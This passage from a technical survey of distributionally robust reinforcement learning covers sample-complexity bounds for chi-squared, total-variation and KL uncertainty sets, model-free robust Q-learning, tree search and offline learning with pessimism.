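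The larger improvement was from S² to S, which cuts the sample bound by a factor of 1,000 in a problem with 1,000 states. It was difficult because the learner computes the next-state values from the same draws it uses to average them, and a standard concentration inequality covers only values fixed before the draws. The early proofs solved this by requiring the estimate to be accurate for every possible value function at once. A value function has S coordinates, so this adds a factor of S.

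Xu and colleagues use separate draws for each time step, so the values at step h+1 are independent of the draws at step h. A discounted problem has only one model for all steps, so Shi and colleagues needed another way to obtain independence. For each state s, they construct a copy of the estimated problem in which s leads only back to itself and gives a fixed reward u. The values in this copy don't depend on the draws made at s. For a chi-squared ball, they equal the values in the original problem when u is (1−γ) times the estimated value of s. That value isn't known in advance, so the proof covers a fine grid of possible u, which adds only a logarithm because u is a single number.

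The 2023 and 2026 upper bounds hold for every ε up to 1/(1−γ), so they require no minimum sample size beyond what the formula gives. They also hold for any planner that solves the estimated problem accurately enough.

### Lower bounds and the range that remains open

*Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* gave the first lower bound, which equals the ordinary requirement when σ is below about 1−γ and falls to SA/((1−γ)²σε²) above that. The upper bounds at the time increased with σ, so it was unclear whether a larger ball makes learning harder or easier.

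Shi and colleagues replaced it in 2023 with a lower bound that has three ranges:

- SA/((1−γ)³ε²) for σ below (1−γ)/4;
- σSA/((1−γ)⁴(1+σ)⁴ε²) from there up to about 1/(1−γ);
- σSA/ε² for larger σ.

When the radius σ is near 1, the lower and upper bounds match, and both exceed the sample requirement of ordinary RL by a factor of 1/(1−γ). Robustness against a chi-squared ball can therefore require a hundred times as many samples at γ = 0.99. Away from σ = 1 the bounds no longer match, and for many larger radii the lower bound falls below the ordinary requirement.

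*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* gives a stronger lower bound, which it credits to the 2023 paper together with a 2026 successor:

SA/((1−γ)³ε²) · (1 + σ/(1−γ)).

The table compares the 2023 and 2026 bounds at γ = 0.99, as multiples of the ordinary requirement.

| σ | Lower bound, 2023 | Upper bound, 2023 | Lower bound, 2026 | Upper bound, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
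| 0.0001 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 101 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 125 | 26 | 51 |
| 1 | 6 | 200 | 101 | 101 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 1,100 | 1,001 | 1,001 |

The 2026 bounds match when σ is below about (1−γ)² or above about 1. Between those values, the upper bound grows like √σ, while the lower bound grows like σ only once σ passes 1−γ. The monograph says the bounds differ by a factor of at most √(1/(1−γ)), which is 10 at γ = 0.99. Evaluating the two formulas at that γ gives a largest ratio of about 5.5, near σ = 0.008.

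Many practical radii fall in this open range. At a radius of 0.017, which covers the estimation error of 1,000 samples with 10 next states, the two bounds differ by a factor of about five. At σ = 0.2, the radius in the Gambler's Problem experiments, they differ by a factor of about two. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) still listed these bounds as the best available for chi-squared in November 2026.

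### Where the extra error comes from

The proof of the 2023 upper bound starts by splitting the gap between the best robust policy and the learned one into three parts:

1. the error in estimating the robust value of the best policy;
2. the error from stopping the planner after finitely many iterations;
3. the error in estimating the robust value of the learned policy.

A fourth term, the difference between the two policies' values in the estimated problem, can be dropped because no policy has a higher value there than the planner's exact solution. The planning error shrinks quickly with more iterations, so the two estimation errors determine the required sample size.

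Each update computes the mean of capped values minus √σ times their standard deviation. With N draws and values up to 1/(1−γ), the estimated mean and standard deviation are each off by at most about 1/((1−γ)√N), so the update is off by about (1+√σ)/((1−γ)√N). These errors accumulate over the effective horizon of about 1/(1−γ) steps, which multiplies them by another 1/(1−γ). Setting the result equal to ε and solving for N gives (1+σ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²), up to a constant.

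The errors in the mean and the standard deviation behave differently when a bad event is rare, which this argument does not account for. Suppose a next state has nominal probability p and is worth g less than the alternative. The error in the mean is about g√(p/N), which shrinks with p. The standard deviation is about g√p, and an error of √(p/N) in p changes it by about g/(2√N), however small p is. For example, if the true probability is 0.0001 and the estimate is 0.0002, the adversary at σ = 0.25 raises them to about 0.0051 and 0.0073, so the error grows from 0.0001 to about 0.0022.

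In ordinary reinforcement learning, the number of samples needed grows with the cube of 1/(1−γ) rather than the fourth power, because the variances along a trajectory can't all be large at once. That argument helps with the error in the mean, but the error in the standard deviation stays large even where the variance is small. Accordingly, the 2026 upper bound has the ordinary cubic term plus a term in σ that grows with the fourth power.

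These bounds describe how the required number of samples scales, but they are not useful as sample budgets. The 2023 proof ends with an explicit inequality whose constant is 24 before squaring. For 1,000 state-action pairs, γ = 0.99, σ = 0.25, ε = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the inequality requires about ten trillion draws per pair.

### Two models that are hard to tell apart

For the lower bound, Shi and colleagues construct two nominal models that are hard to tell apart from samples but have different optimal robust actions. The agent starts in state 0, where the reward is 0. Each of two actions moves it to state 1 with some probability and otherwise leaves it there. Once in state 1, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step. One action is slightly more likely to reach state 1, and the two models differ only in which action that is.

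The lower of the two probabilities is σ/(1+σ), the largest nominal probability that the adversary can reduce to zero. With σ = 1 it is 0.5, and an agent who takes that action never leaves state 0 in the worst case. If the better action has nominal probability 0.51, the adversary can reduce it only to about 0.01, which at γ = 0.99 is enough for a robust value of about 50. The robust values of the two actions therefore differ by about half of the largest possible value, although their nominal values are almost the same, 98.02 and 98.06.

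The same example gives the rate. If the better action's probability exceeds σ/(1+σ) by a small Δ, the adversary leaves it a probability of about Δ(1+σ)/2. The robust value is then about Δ(1+σ)/(2(1−γ)²). For the gap to equal ε, Δ must be about 2(1−γ)²ε/(1+σ). Telling two probabilities apart takes a number of draws proportional to their variance divided by the squared difference. The variance here is σ/(1+σ)², so the number is proportional to

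σ / ((1−γ)⁴ε²).

The simulator draws the same number of samples, N, for every state-action pair, so the total is SA times N. This total matches the 2026 lower bound once σ exceeds 1−γ. The 2023 proof estimates the same quantities more loosely and loses a factor of (1+σ)⁴, so its bound decreases as σ grows beyond 1/3.

### Why total variation can save samples

For a total variation ball of radius σ, Shi and colleagues prove that the requirement is

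SA / ((1−γ)² · max(1−γ, σ) · ε²).

The upper bound holds for ε up to 1/√max(1−γ, σ), and the lower bound matches it for almost the full range of radii. For σ below 1−γ, a robust policy needs as many samples as a standard one. For larger radii, it needs fewer by a factor of σ/(1−γ).

One reason is that the adversary compresses the values. Under total variation, it can send a share σ of any transition to the worst state, wherever the agent is. If the best state has value M and the worst has value m, then M is at most 1 + γ((1−σ)M + σm). Rearranging gives

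M − m ≤ 1/(1−γ+γσ).

At γ = 0.99 and radius 0.5, the values of any two states differ by at most about 2, compared with almost 100 in an ordinary problem. This small range makes it easy to average next-state values accurately. In the chi-squared example above, however, state 1 leads only to itself, so the adversary can't change its transitions and its value stays at 100.

The other reason is that total variation doesn't amplify errors in the centre. The adversary adds the same amount to an event's probability whatever the estimate is, until the probability reaches 1. If the learner estimates 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, the worst-case probabilities also differ by 0.0001. An error in the estimate moves a total variation ball but leaves its shape essentially unchanged, whereas a chi-squared ball also changes shape with its centre.

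A chi-squared ball of radius 1 lies inside a total variation ball of radius 0.5, but at γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 it needs about 5,000 times as many draws. The rates per state-action pair are about 100 million draws for the chi-squared ball, 1 million for the ordinary non-robust problem and 20,000 for the total variation ball.

Needing fewer samples is not enough reason to choose total variation, however, because a near-optimal policy for the total variation ball may be far from optimal for the chi-squared ball inside it. With radius 0.5, the total variation adversary can send half of all transitions to the worst state at every step, and the policy learned from fewer samples is optimized for that case.

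### Samples for the penalised problem

Yang and colleagues analyse the penalised form with the same simulator and the chi-squared penalty. They bound the error in the estimated optimal value by

max(1/(λ(1−γ)²), λ) / ((1−γ)√N).

Solving for N gives 1/(λ²(1−γ)⁶ε²) samples per state-action pair when λ is below 1/(1−γ), and λ²/((1−γ)²ε²) when it is above. These sample counts concern the accuracy of a value, so a guarantee for the learned policy could require more.

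Their lower bound is proportional to λ²/((1−γ)³ε²) per pair when λ is at most of order 1−γ. For larger λ it rises in proportion to λ until it levels off at a sixteenth of the ordinary rate. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the two bounds are far apart:

| λ | Lower bound, draws per pair | Upper bound, draws per pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10¹⁶ |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10¹² |
| 100 | 60,000 | 10⁸ |
| 1,000 | 60,000 | 10¹⁰ |

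As λ grows, the penalised problem turns into the ordinary one, so the true requirement must approach the million samples that the ordinary problem needs. The upper bound rises beyond λ = 100 only because it is loose. The true requirement is still an open question for small λ, where the lower bound falls and the upper bound rises.

Yang and colleagues follow the lower bound, writing that a small λ "leads to small sample complexity but conservative policy" and citing an analogy between λ and 1/σ. The lower bound then available for the ball decreased as σ grew, so a stronger adversary seemed to require fewer samples. That bound was correct but weak, and the ones that replaced it increase with σ, so by the same analogy a small λ should require more samples.

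A learner can need many samples to do well against a strong penalised adversary, even when there is only one decision to make. Suppose an action leads to a permanent state worth 100, or with small probability p to a permanent state worth 0. The earlier formula for a strong adversary gives the penalised value as λ(1−p)/p whenever p is at least λ/50. Discounting the one step changes this by only 1%. With λ = 1, the action is worth 49 if p is 0.02 and about 32 if p is 0.03. With λ = 0.1, it is worth about 50 if p is 0.002 and about 33 if p is 0.003. In both cases a learner who confuses the two probabilities may lose about 17, but telling 0.002 from 0.003 takes about ten times as many draws as telling 0.02 from 0.03.

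In general, an agent who must choose between two such actions needs a number of draws per pair that grows at least in proportion to

1 / (λ(1−γ)³ε²),

for λ up to about a quarter of 1/(1−γ) and ε up to about an eighth of it. The reason is that a smaller λ lets rarer events dominate the value, and rare events take longer to measure. So in the worst case a small λ needs more samples. How many more remains unsettled, since the example gives growth like 1/λ and the upper bound allows 1/λ², with three further powers of 1/(1−γ).

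### Long-run average reward

Some tasks have no natural discount factor, so the agent maximises its long-run average reward per step. The bounds then no longer depend on the effective horizon and need another measure of how long mistakes last. Lu and colleagues use the span of the robust bias function. The bias of a state is the extra total reward that the agent collects by starting there, relative to the long-run average, and the span is the largest difference in bias between two states.

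Let p_min be the smallest positive probability in the nominal model. For a family of sets that includes the chi-squared ball, they prove that the optimal robust average reward can be estimated to within ε from

SA · span² / (p_min · ε²)

draws, and that a policy within ε of the best takes

SA · span² / (p_min² · ε²).

The algorithm solves a discounted problem with γ close to 1 and doesn't need the span as an input. With p_min = 0.01, a span of 10 and ε = 0.05, the rates give 4 million draws per state-action pair for the value and 400 million for the policy. In the experiment, the error shrank like 1/√N, matching the theoretical rate.

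The result assumes less about the nominal model than earlier ones did, only that the states that matter in the long run can reach each other under some policy. Lu and colleagues list two bounds with stronger requirements. A 2025 bound by Chen and colleagues has only one factor of 1/p_min, but it requires the influence of the starting state to fade at a uniform rate under every policy. A 2026 bound for chi-squared by Roch and colleagues has no factor of 1/p_min, but it requires every policy to connect all the states, and its measure of span can be larger. It is unclear whether the second factor of 1/p_min is necessary under the weaker assumption or is an artifact of the proof, because none of these results comes with a matching lower bound for learning a policy.

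The guarantee also covers only chi-squared balls with σ below p_min, the condition described earlier. With a radius this small, the adversary can't double the probability of the rarest event.

### Kullback–Leibler balls and rare events

The discounted chi-squared bounds don't contain p_min, and those for the Kullback–Leibler ball do. Wang and colleagues prove that for a Kullback–Leibler radius δ between 0 and 1, the ordinary requirement has to grow by a factor of at most

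1 + min(e^(δ/p_min), √δ/p_min, 1/p_min) + √δ/(1−γ).

For δ between 1−γ and log(1/p_min), they also prove that it must grow by at least the largest of 1, δe^δ/(1−γ) and δ²(1−γ)/p_min.

The difference comes from events that the learner has never seen. If a bad next state doesn't appear in N draws, its probability is probably at most a few times 1/N. A chi-squared adversary can raise this probability only to around √(σ/N), so ignoring the state causes an error no larger than those the learner already makes. A Kullback–Leibler adversary isn't limited in this way. With a radius of 0.22, it can raise a probability of one in a hundred million to about 0.017, whereas a chi-squared adversary with σ = 0.25 can raise it only to 0.00005. Under Kullback–Leibler uncertainty, the learner must therefore take enough draws to see every next state that the nominal model can produce.

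At γ = 0.99 and p_min = 10⁻⁶, the Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.22 needs at least about 500 times as many samples as the ordinary problem, while the chi-squared ball with σ = 0.25 needs at most about 51 times as many. The Kullback–Leibler upper bound is about 470,000 times the ordinary requirement, so the Kullback–Leibler requirement is much less certain than the chi-squared one. Wang and colleagues obtain their upper bound by relating the error of each update to the variance of the values under the worst-case model. They write that the approach extends to similar uncertainty sets, so it might also narrow the gap between the chi-squared bounds.

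Once the Kullback–Leibler radius δ reaches log(1/p_min), the adversary can make any possible next state certain, so it matters only which next states are possible. Wang and colleagues prove that the problem then requires SA/p_min samples, with no dependence on ε or γ.

The same reasoning applies to the chi-squared ball once σ reaches (1−p_min)/p_min. Suppose σ = 99 and every positive nominal probability is at least 0.01. A learner who knows this can take a few hundred to a few thousand draws per state-action pair, then plan for the worst next state it has seen. The general rate at σ = 99, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 is about ten billion draws per pair. The two figures are compatible because the hard example for σ = 99 has an outcome with probability just under 0.01, which the adversary can't quite make certain. The learner needs the extra draws to find out whether the probability is above or below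 0.01.

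## Can the robust update be learned without a stored model or a finite list of states?

Robust value iteration stores an estimate of the nominal transition probabilities, which takes up to S²A numbers for S states and A actions. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10 million numbers, compared with 10,000 for the Q-values. A robot whose position varies continuously has infinitely many states, so the estimate can't be stored as a table.

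Ordinary Q-learning needs no table of transition probabilities. After each observed transition to a next state s′, it moves Q(s,a) a small step towards r + γV(s′) and discards the transition. The errors of single updates cancel out over time because V(s′) is an unbiased estimate of the expected next-state value, but with a chi-squared ball they don't cancel.

### Why one sampled next state is not enough

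The worst-case expected value over a chi-squared ball of radius σ is E[V] − √(σ·Var[V]), with the values capped if necessary. A single sampled next state s′ has no variance, so the formula returns V(s′). A learner that applies the formula to one sample at a time therefore learns the ordinary, non-robust values, whatever σ is.

Larger batches reduce this error but don't remove it. At σ = 0.25, the 10-or-0 action from earlier has a worst-case value of 7.5. The table shows the average result when the learner estimates the probabilities from a few draws and puts them into the formula.

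| Draws in the batch | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average estimate | 9.00 | 8.55 | 8.24 | 7.95 | 7.72 | 7.50 |

For a fixed η, the dual objective is convex in the nominal probabilities, so its maximum over η is convex too. By Jensen's inequality, the average of this maximum over noisy estimates of the probabilities is at least its value at the true probabilities. A learner who relies on small batches therefore underestimates, on average, how much the adversary can lower the value.

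Another approach is to treat the dual variables as unknowns and adjust them after every draw, by stochastic gradient steps. With its multiplier λ written out, the dual for the ball is

max over η and λ ≥ 0 of { η − λ(1+σ) − E[(η−V)₊²]/(4λ) }.

The expectation is no longer inside a nonlinear function, so one sampled next state gives an unbiased gradient, but that gradient can be very large when the multiplier λ is small. The derivative with respect to η is 1 − (η−V(s′))₊/(2λ). If η exceeds V(s′) by 10, this is −4 at λ = 1 and −499 at λ = 0.01. The learner can't rule out small values of λ in advance, because the best λ is sometimes zero, as it is for the 10-or-0 action when σ is 9 or more.

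### Learning the dual variables from single draws

Yang and colleagues avoid small multipliers by fixing λ, which turns the problem into the penalised one. With V held fixed during each sweep, their algorithm does the following at every state-action pair:

1. Start η at a fixed value and draw T′ next states from the simulator. After each draw, add a small multiple of 1 − (η−V(s′))₊/(2λ) to η, and keep η inside a bounded interval.
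2. Draw one more next state and compute y = η − λ − (η−V(s′))₊²/(4λ).
3. Move Q(s,a) a small step towards r + γy.

Step 2 uses an extra draw because η depends on the earlier ones. The fresh draw gives an unbiased estimate of the dual objective at the current η. Any remaining bias comes from stopping before η reaches its best value, which makes the estimate too low on average because the dual is a maximum.

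For the 10-or-0 action at λ = 3, the best η is 15. Drawing 10 gives y ≈ 9.92 and drawing 0 gives y = −6.75, and their probability-weighted average is the correct 8.25. The standard deviation of y is 5, compared with 3 in ordinary Q-learning.

This procedure stores one Q-value per pair, but the proven number of draws is very large. To bring all Q-values within ε of the optimal ones, it is enough to take

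SA/((1−γ)⁷ε⁴) · max( 1/(λ²(1−γ)⁴), 16λ² )

draws, apart from constants and logarithms. The fourth power of 1/ε appears because the number of sweeps and the number of draws per sweep both grow like 1/ε². At γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and λ = 100, the formula gives about 10¹⁹ draws per pair, compared with 10⁸ when the learner stores a model.

A second version learns from a single trajectory. It stores an η next to each Q-value and updates both for the state-action pair the agent has just visited, taking larger steps for η so that η can keep up with the changing Q-values. Yang and colleagues assume that the trajectory quickly forgets its starting point and that the dual objective is curved enough near its best η, and they verify the second condition for chi-squared. At λ = 1/(1−γ), the number of steps grows like 1/ε³ and like 1/d⁹, where d is the share of time spent at the least visited pair. With 1,000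 pairs, d is at most 0.001, so 1/d⁹ is at least 10²⁷.

The experiments used the ten-state chain mentioned earlier and needed far less data than the bounds suggest. With the simulator version, more draws per sweep gave smaller errors, and the final error fell as λ rose from 0.5 to 10. The trajectory version ran for 4 million steps and did badly at λ = 0.5, where the gradients are largest. Both tests measured the error in the Q-values, not how well the policies performed under changed transitions.

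In *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning*, Mandal, Murthy and Srikant keep the chi-squared ball constraint. They start from the dual with the square root and replace √z with the minimum of z/(2u) + u/2 over positive u. For fixed dual variables, the expectation then enters linearly, so one draw gives an unbiased estimate of the objective. Substituting λ = u/(2√(1+σ)) shows that this objective is the two-variable dual above. Learning u for each state-action pair therefore amounts to learning the penalty weight that reproduces the ball exactly for that pair.

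Requiring u to be at least some ℓ > 0 keeps the gradients bounded. This lowers the estimated worst case by at most ½ℓ√(1+σ), and doesn't change it where the best u is already above ℓ. In the 10-or-0 example, the best u is about 6.7, so any ℓ below that leaves the estimate unchanged.

Their method also replaces the table of Q-values with a weighted sum of features, so the number of stored weights depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Fitting this sum after an update can undo the shrinking of errors that value iteration relies on. They therefore hold the values fixed for a block of the trajectory, use its first part to fit η and u, and use the rest to fit Q. Their error bound holds for every discount factor, while earlier analyses needed extra conditions. If the features can represent the robust updates accurately enough, a trajectory whose length grows like 1/ε⁶ suffices.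 The power is this high because ℓ must shrink with ε and the gradients grow like 1/ℓ².

On the cliff-walking grid, after 6 million transitions, a floor ℓ of 0.1 or 0.3 gave Q-values closer to the exact robust solution than a floor of 1. The policy from ordinary Q-learning earned more reward near the nominal slip probability of 0.1, but the learned robust policy stayed closer to the exact robust policy near the worst slip probability in the ball.

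### Random batch sizes that cancel the bias

The batch formula from the table is still usable if the learner corrects its bias. Wang and colleagues do this in their 2024 paper with multilevel Monte Carlo, a technique that estimates a limit by sampling the differences between successive approximations. For each update of a pair, their algorithm does the following:

1. Draw one next state s₀ and record V(s₀).
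2. Pick a random level n = 0, 1, 2, …, with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.
3. If n is at most a threshold N_max, draw 2ⁿ⁺¹ further next states. Compute the worst case from the whole batch and from each half of it, and subtract the average of the two halves from the whole.
4. Multiply this difference by 2ⁿ⁺¹ and add it to V(s₀). If n is above the threshold, use V(s₀) alone.

The average difference at level n is the gap between two neighbouring columns of the table, which is −0.45 at level 0, −0.31 at level 1 and −0.29 at level 2. Multiplying by 2ⁿ⁺¹ compensates for how rarely the algorithm picks level n, so on average each gap counts in full. Adding the gaps to the single-draw average of 9 brings it down towards 7.5.

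Earlier versions had no threshold and needed infinitely many draws on average. Here level n has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ and uses 2ⁿ⁺¹ draws, so each level adds one draw to the average, which is N_max + 2 in total. The threshold leaves a bias of order N_max/2^(N_max/2), while the variance grows only in proportion to N_max.

For T sweeps over all pairs, the paper sets N_max to 2·log₂T. With a million sweeps that is about 40, so an update takes 42 draws on average, but some batches are much larger. A million sweeps over 1,000 pairs make a billion updates, and the highest level among them is typically around 30, so that update takes about two billion draws. The algorithm can discard the batch afterwards, but it must count the pair's next states while processing it.

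For the chi-squared ball, the total number of draws needed to bring the Q-values within ε (in root mean square) is

SA / ((1−γ)⁵ε²).

Wang and colleagues present this as the first finite-sample bound for a model-free method with a chi-squared ball. The bound assumes a simulator and also covers an adversary who changes the reward distributions. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the rate is 10¹⁰ draws per state-action pair. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* gives an upper bound of about 10⁸ at σ = 1 for a method that stores the model.

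Even this comparison favors the model-free method, because its 10¹⁰ draws guarantee only accurate Q-values, while the 10⁸ draws guarantee a near-optimal policy. Guaranteeing a near-optimal policy would raise the power of 1/(1−γ) from five to seven, by the earlier bound on the greedy policy's loss. The rate also omits σ, but the lower bound for any algorithm grows with σ, so the hidden constant must depend on it. Wang and colleagues expect variance reduction, a standard way of reusing earlier estimates, to improve the dependence on the horizon. Their main text contains no experiments.

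### States that no table can list

If the state is continuous, a learner visits almost every state at most once, and can learn about one state only from others nearby. Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues still store a model in *Distributionally Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces*, but as a smooth function instead of a table. They assume that the next state is f(s,a) plus Gaussian noise, where f is unknown and a chosen kernel describes its smoothness. A Gaussian process then predicts f at every state and action, with a standard deviation that is small near past samples and large far from them.

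The learner queries the simulator where this standard deviation is largest, updates the process and repeats. This rule doesn't use rewards, so the learner learns the dynamics equally well everywhere, including in places a good policy never visits. After N queries, the learner plans for the worst case around the predicted dynamics.

Without the noise, the chi-squared ball would contain only the nominal model. The divergence caused by an error in f depends on the error's size relative to the noise. If the predicted mean is off by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the learned model's divergence from the true one is about 0.01.

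With the radius converted to σ, the number of queries that suffices for a suboptimality gap of ε is proportional to

( (1+σ)/(√(1+σ)−1) )⁴ · β²d²Γ / ((1−γ)⁸ε⁴).

Here d is the number of state coordinates, β sets the width of the confidence bounds, and Γ measures how much N queries can reveal about f. For many common kernels, Γ grows more slowly than N. The number of states doesn't appear. The first factor, about 12,600 at σ = 0.25, is the square of the factor that inflated the early simulator bounds at small radii. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the worse power of ε to a different form of the dual, which they needed because the usual form covers only finite state spaces.

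The experiments used three standard control tasks, which were swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and reaching with a two-joint arm. The method queried the simulator 60 times for the pendulum, 150 for the cart and 2,000 for the arm, then trained the policy on data from the learned model. Training the same kind of policy directly on the simulator took about 1 million, 225 million and 2 million interactions. The two approaches performed comparably when the test changed the pendulum's length, the cart's force or the joints' stiffness.

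These results support the sampling rule more than the chi-squared ball. The policy step was Robust Fitted Q-Iteration, a method for logged data whose published version uses total variation. The offline methods also performed better under changes than the online ones, even when they were not designed to be robust. Computation limits the approach too, because with 2,000 queries and eight state coordinates, the Gaussian process must invert a matrix with 16,000 rows.

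### Searching from the current state only

An agent that can simulate before it acts doesn't need values for every state. Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method used in AlphaGo, simulates many trajectories from the current state and gathers them in a tree. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) adds the uncertainty set to this method.

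In each simulation, the algorithm moves down the tree by choosing the action with the highest estimated value plus a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. It draws next states from the nominal model, and when it reaches a new state or the maximum depth, it estimates the value with a simple fixed policy. On the way back up, it updates the counts of next states for each state-action pair and computes the worst-case value over the ball around the observed frequencies. A state's value is an average of its actions' values, weighted towards the better ones.

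The worst-case step again uses the biased batch formula. The search relies on the bias fading as the counts grow rather than correcting it. Counts can grow only if the same next states recur, so the proof assumes finitely many next states per action. The total number of states may still be very large.

The theorem covers chi-squared and three other uncertainty sets. With n simulations, the expected estimate at the root differs from the robust value of the depth-limited tree by order 1/√n, the same order as without robustness. The theorem assumes that each node has a single best action. Dam and colleagues state that they don't determine how the constant depends on the number of states, the number of actions or the depth, so a user can't work out from the theorem how many simulations to run.

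They tested the search with γ = 0.99 and radius 0.5 over 100 random seeds. The table gives success rates (%) on Frozen Lake when the planner assumed a slip probability of 0.3.

| Slip probability in the test | Ordinary search | Total variation | Chi-squared | Wasserstein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 15 | 18 | 55 | 58 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 12 | 35 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 20 |

In the middle row, the ordinary search succeeded in 10% of games and the chi-squared search in 35%, even though the planner's model is exact there and the best ordinary policy should succeed about as often as any other. The ordinary search was evidently far from its optimum, so much of the difference in the other rows may also come from better search rather than protection against a wrong model.

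A similar doubt applies to the Gambler's Problem, where Dam and colleagues attribute the robust variants' steadier results to smaller bets. But with a nominal heads probability of 0.6 and σ = 0.5, the worst coin in the ball lands heads with probability about 0.25, and large bets are the better strategy against such a coin. On an option-pricing task, where the planner assumed the price rises with probability 0.5, the ordinary search's reward fell from about 5 to near 0 when the true probability was 0.8, while the robust variants' rewards stayed roughly constant.

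### Neural networks

Few deep reinforcement learning papers from 2025 and 2026 use chi-squared sets. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines a Kullback–Leibler set with soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for continuous actions. On five control tasks, it earned up to 9.8 times the average reward of ordinary soft actor-critic under perturbations. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) uses the Sinkhorn distance, a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance, on problems including portfolio choice.

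The only deep-learning test of a chi-squared ball in these two years appears to be a pendulum experiment by Mandal and colleagues. They added a fault to the simulator that reverses the motor's torque with probability 0.1. This gives the adversary an outcome to make more likely, and at σ = 0.25 it can raise the fault probability to 0.25. They represent η and u with separate networks or with weighted sums of the Q-network's features.

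All versions started from the same 150,000 steps of ordinary training and then trained for another 90,000. Over ten random seeds, the two robust versions did about as well as the ordinary one when faults were rarer than in training. At a fault probability of 0.25, their returns were 129 and 125 points higher than the ordinary version's, with 95% intervals of roughly 95 to 164 and 86 to 165.

The comparison is fairly careful, since Mandal and colleagues chose the settings on five other seeds. But they tested only one task, with three possible actions, and compared only against the ordinary method, so the results don't show how the chi-squared ball compares with the Kullback–Leibler and Sinkhorn sets. The error bound doesn't apply here because it assumes fixed features, and the networks' features change during training.

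## How good is a policy learned from a fixed dataset?

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner gets a log of past decisions and can't collect more data. A hospital, for example, may hold years of treatment records but can't let an untrained agent experiment on patients. The log here contains K trajectories of H steps each, generated by a behaviour policy in the nominal environment. The learner didn't choose that policy, which may have rarely or never tried the best actions.

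Tang and colleagues study this problem with the penalised objective. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds H. There is no discounting, so the earlier penalised formulas apply with γ = 1. The suboptimality gap is defined as before, except that it uses penalised values and is measured only from the starting state.

The log contains no data from the adversary's models, and none is needed, because the dual formulas express the worst case through the nominal distribution alone. The quality of the learned policy depends on how much nominal data the log holds for each state and action.

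### Rare states that the adversary makes common

Suppose a robot slips with probability 0.01 in the nominal environment and must then choose a recovery manoeuvre. About ten of 1,000 logged trajectories contain a slip. In the nominal environment, a wrong choice hurts only one run in a hundred. An adversary with a chi-squared ball of radius σ = 0.25 raises the slip probability to 0.06, so the expected loss from the same mistake is six times as large, but the log still has only about ten examples. The log must therefore cover the states that the best robust policy visits under both the nominal model and the adversary's models.

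The chi-squared ball keeps this cost within limits. If an event has nominal probability p, the log contains about Kp examples, and the error in what the learner knows about its aftermath shrinks like 1/√(Kp). The adversary can raise the event's probability to at most p + √(σp). Multiplying the two gives a loss of order

(√p + √σ) / √K,

which stays bounded however rare the event is. At p = 0.0001 and σ = 0.25 it is 0.51/√K. A total variation adversary with radius 0.25 can raise the same event's probability to 0.25, which gives 25/√K, and this figure grows without limit as p shrinks.

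Over many steps the effect can compound. At each step, the nominal average of (P/P0)² is at most 1+σ, so for a trajectory of h steps it is at most (1+σ)^h. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under the adversary's model is at most (1+σ)^(h/2) times the root mean square error under the nominal model. With σ = 0.25, this factor is about 9 after 20 steps and about 70,000 after 100. A log generated by the best robust policy would therefore be enough in principle, but for long tasks it might have to be very large.

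### Why the learner should be pessimistic

The average rewards in a log can also be misleading by chance. Suppose 100 actions each give a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, and the log contains four trials of each. About six actions will have a reward of 10 in all four trials. A learner that picks the action with the highest average will choose one of these and estimate its value as 10, although its true value is 5.

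The chi-squared adversary doesn't correct this mistake. The log contains four tens and no zeros, so the estimated distribution has no variance and the adversary can't change it. An offline robust learner needs separate protections against a changed environment and against limited data.

The usual protection against limited data is the pessimism principle. Before choosing an action, the learner subtracts from each action's estimated value a margin as large as the estimate's plausible error. The literature calls this margin a bonus, even though the learner subtracts it. If the bonus is 5/√n after n trials, an action that averaged 10 over 4 trials drops to 7.5, while an action that averaged 8 over 10,000 trials drops only to 7.95.

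The bonus also determines the size of the gap. Let Γ(s,a) be a bonus that is at least as large as the error in the estimated robust update at (s,a). After the subtraction, every estimate is too low by between 0 and 2Γ(s,a), so the learned policy's penalised value is at least as high as its estimate. Follow the best robust policy from the starting state, and its estimate falls short of its true penalised value by at most 2Γ at each step. The learner prefers its own policy because its estimate is at least as high. Therefore

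gap ≤ 2 · max over P of Σ E[ Γ(s_h,a_h) ],

where the sum runs over the H steps, and the expectation follows the best robust policy in model P. The maximum covers every model that the adversary might choose. The learned policy does not appear on the right-hand side, so the log doesn't have to cover the places that bad policies visit. This weaker requirement goes by the name of partial coverage.

### Transitions built from shared factors

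A table of states and actions is often too large for any log to cover. Tang and colleagues assume instead that d known features describe each state-action pair. The features φ₁(s,a), …, φ_d(s,a) are non-negative and sum to 1, and the nominal model mixes d unknown distributions in these proportions:

P0(s′|s,a) = Σ φ_i(s,a) · μ0_i(s′).

The distributions μ0_i are the factors, and they may differ between time steps. For a stock price, each factor could correspond to one of d anchor prices, and a price halfway between two anchors would have weight ½ on each. Rewards are also linear in the features, with known coefficients θ_i.

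The adversary may replace each factor μ0_i by another distribution μ_i, at a price of λ·φ_i(s,a)·χ²(μ_i‖μ0_i), but it can't touch the features. This restriction is called d-rectangularity. It gives the penalised Q-function a simple form:

Q(s,a) = Σ φ_i(s,a) · (θ_i + w_i), with w_i = min over μ_i of { E[V] + λ·χ²(μ_i‖μ0_i) },

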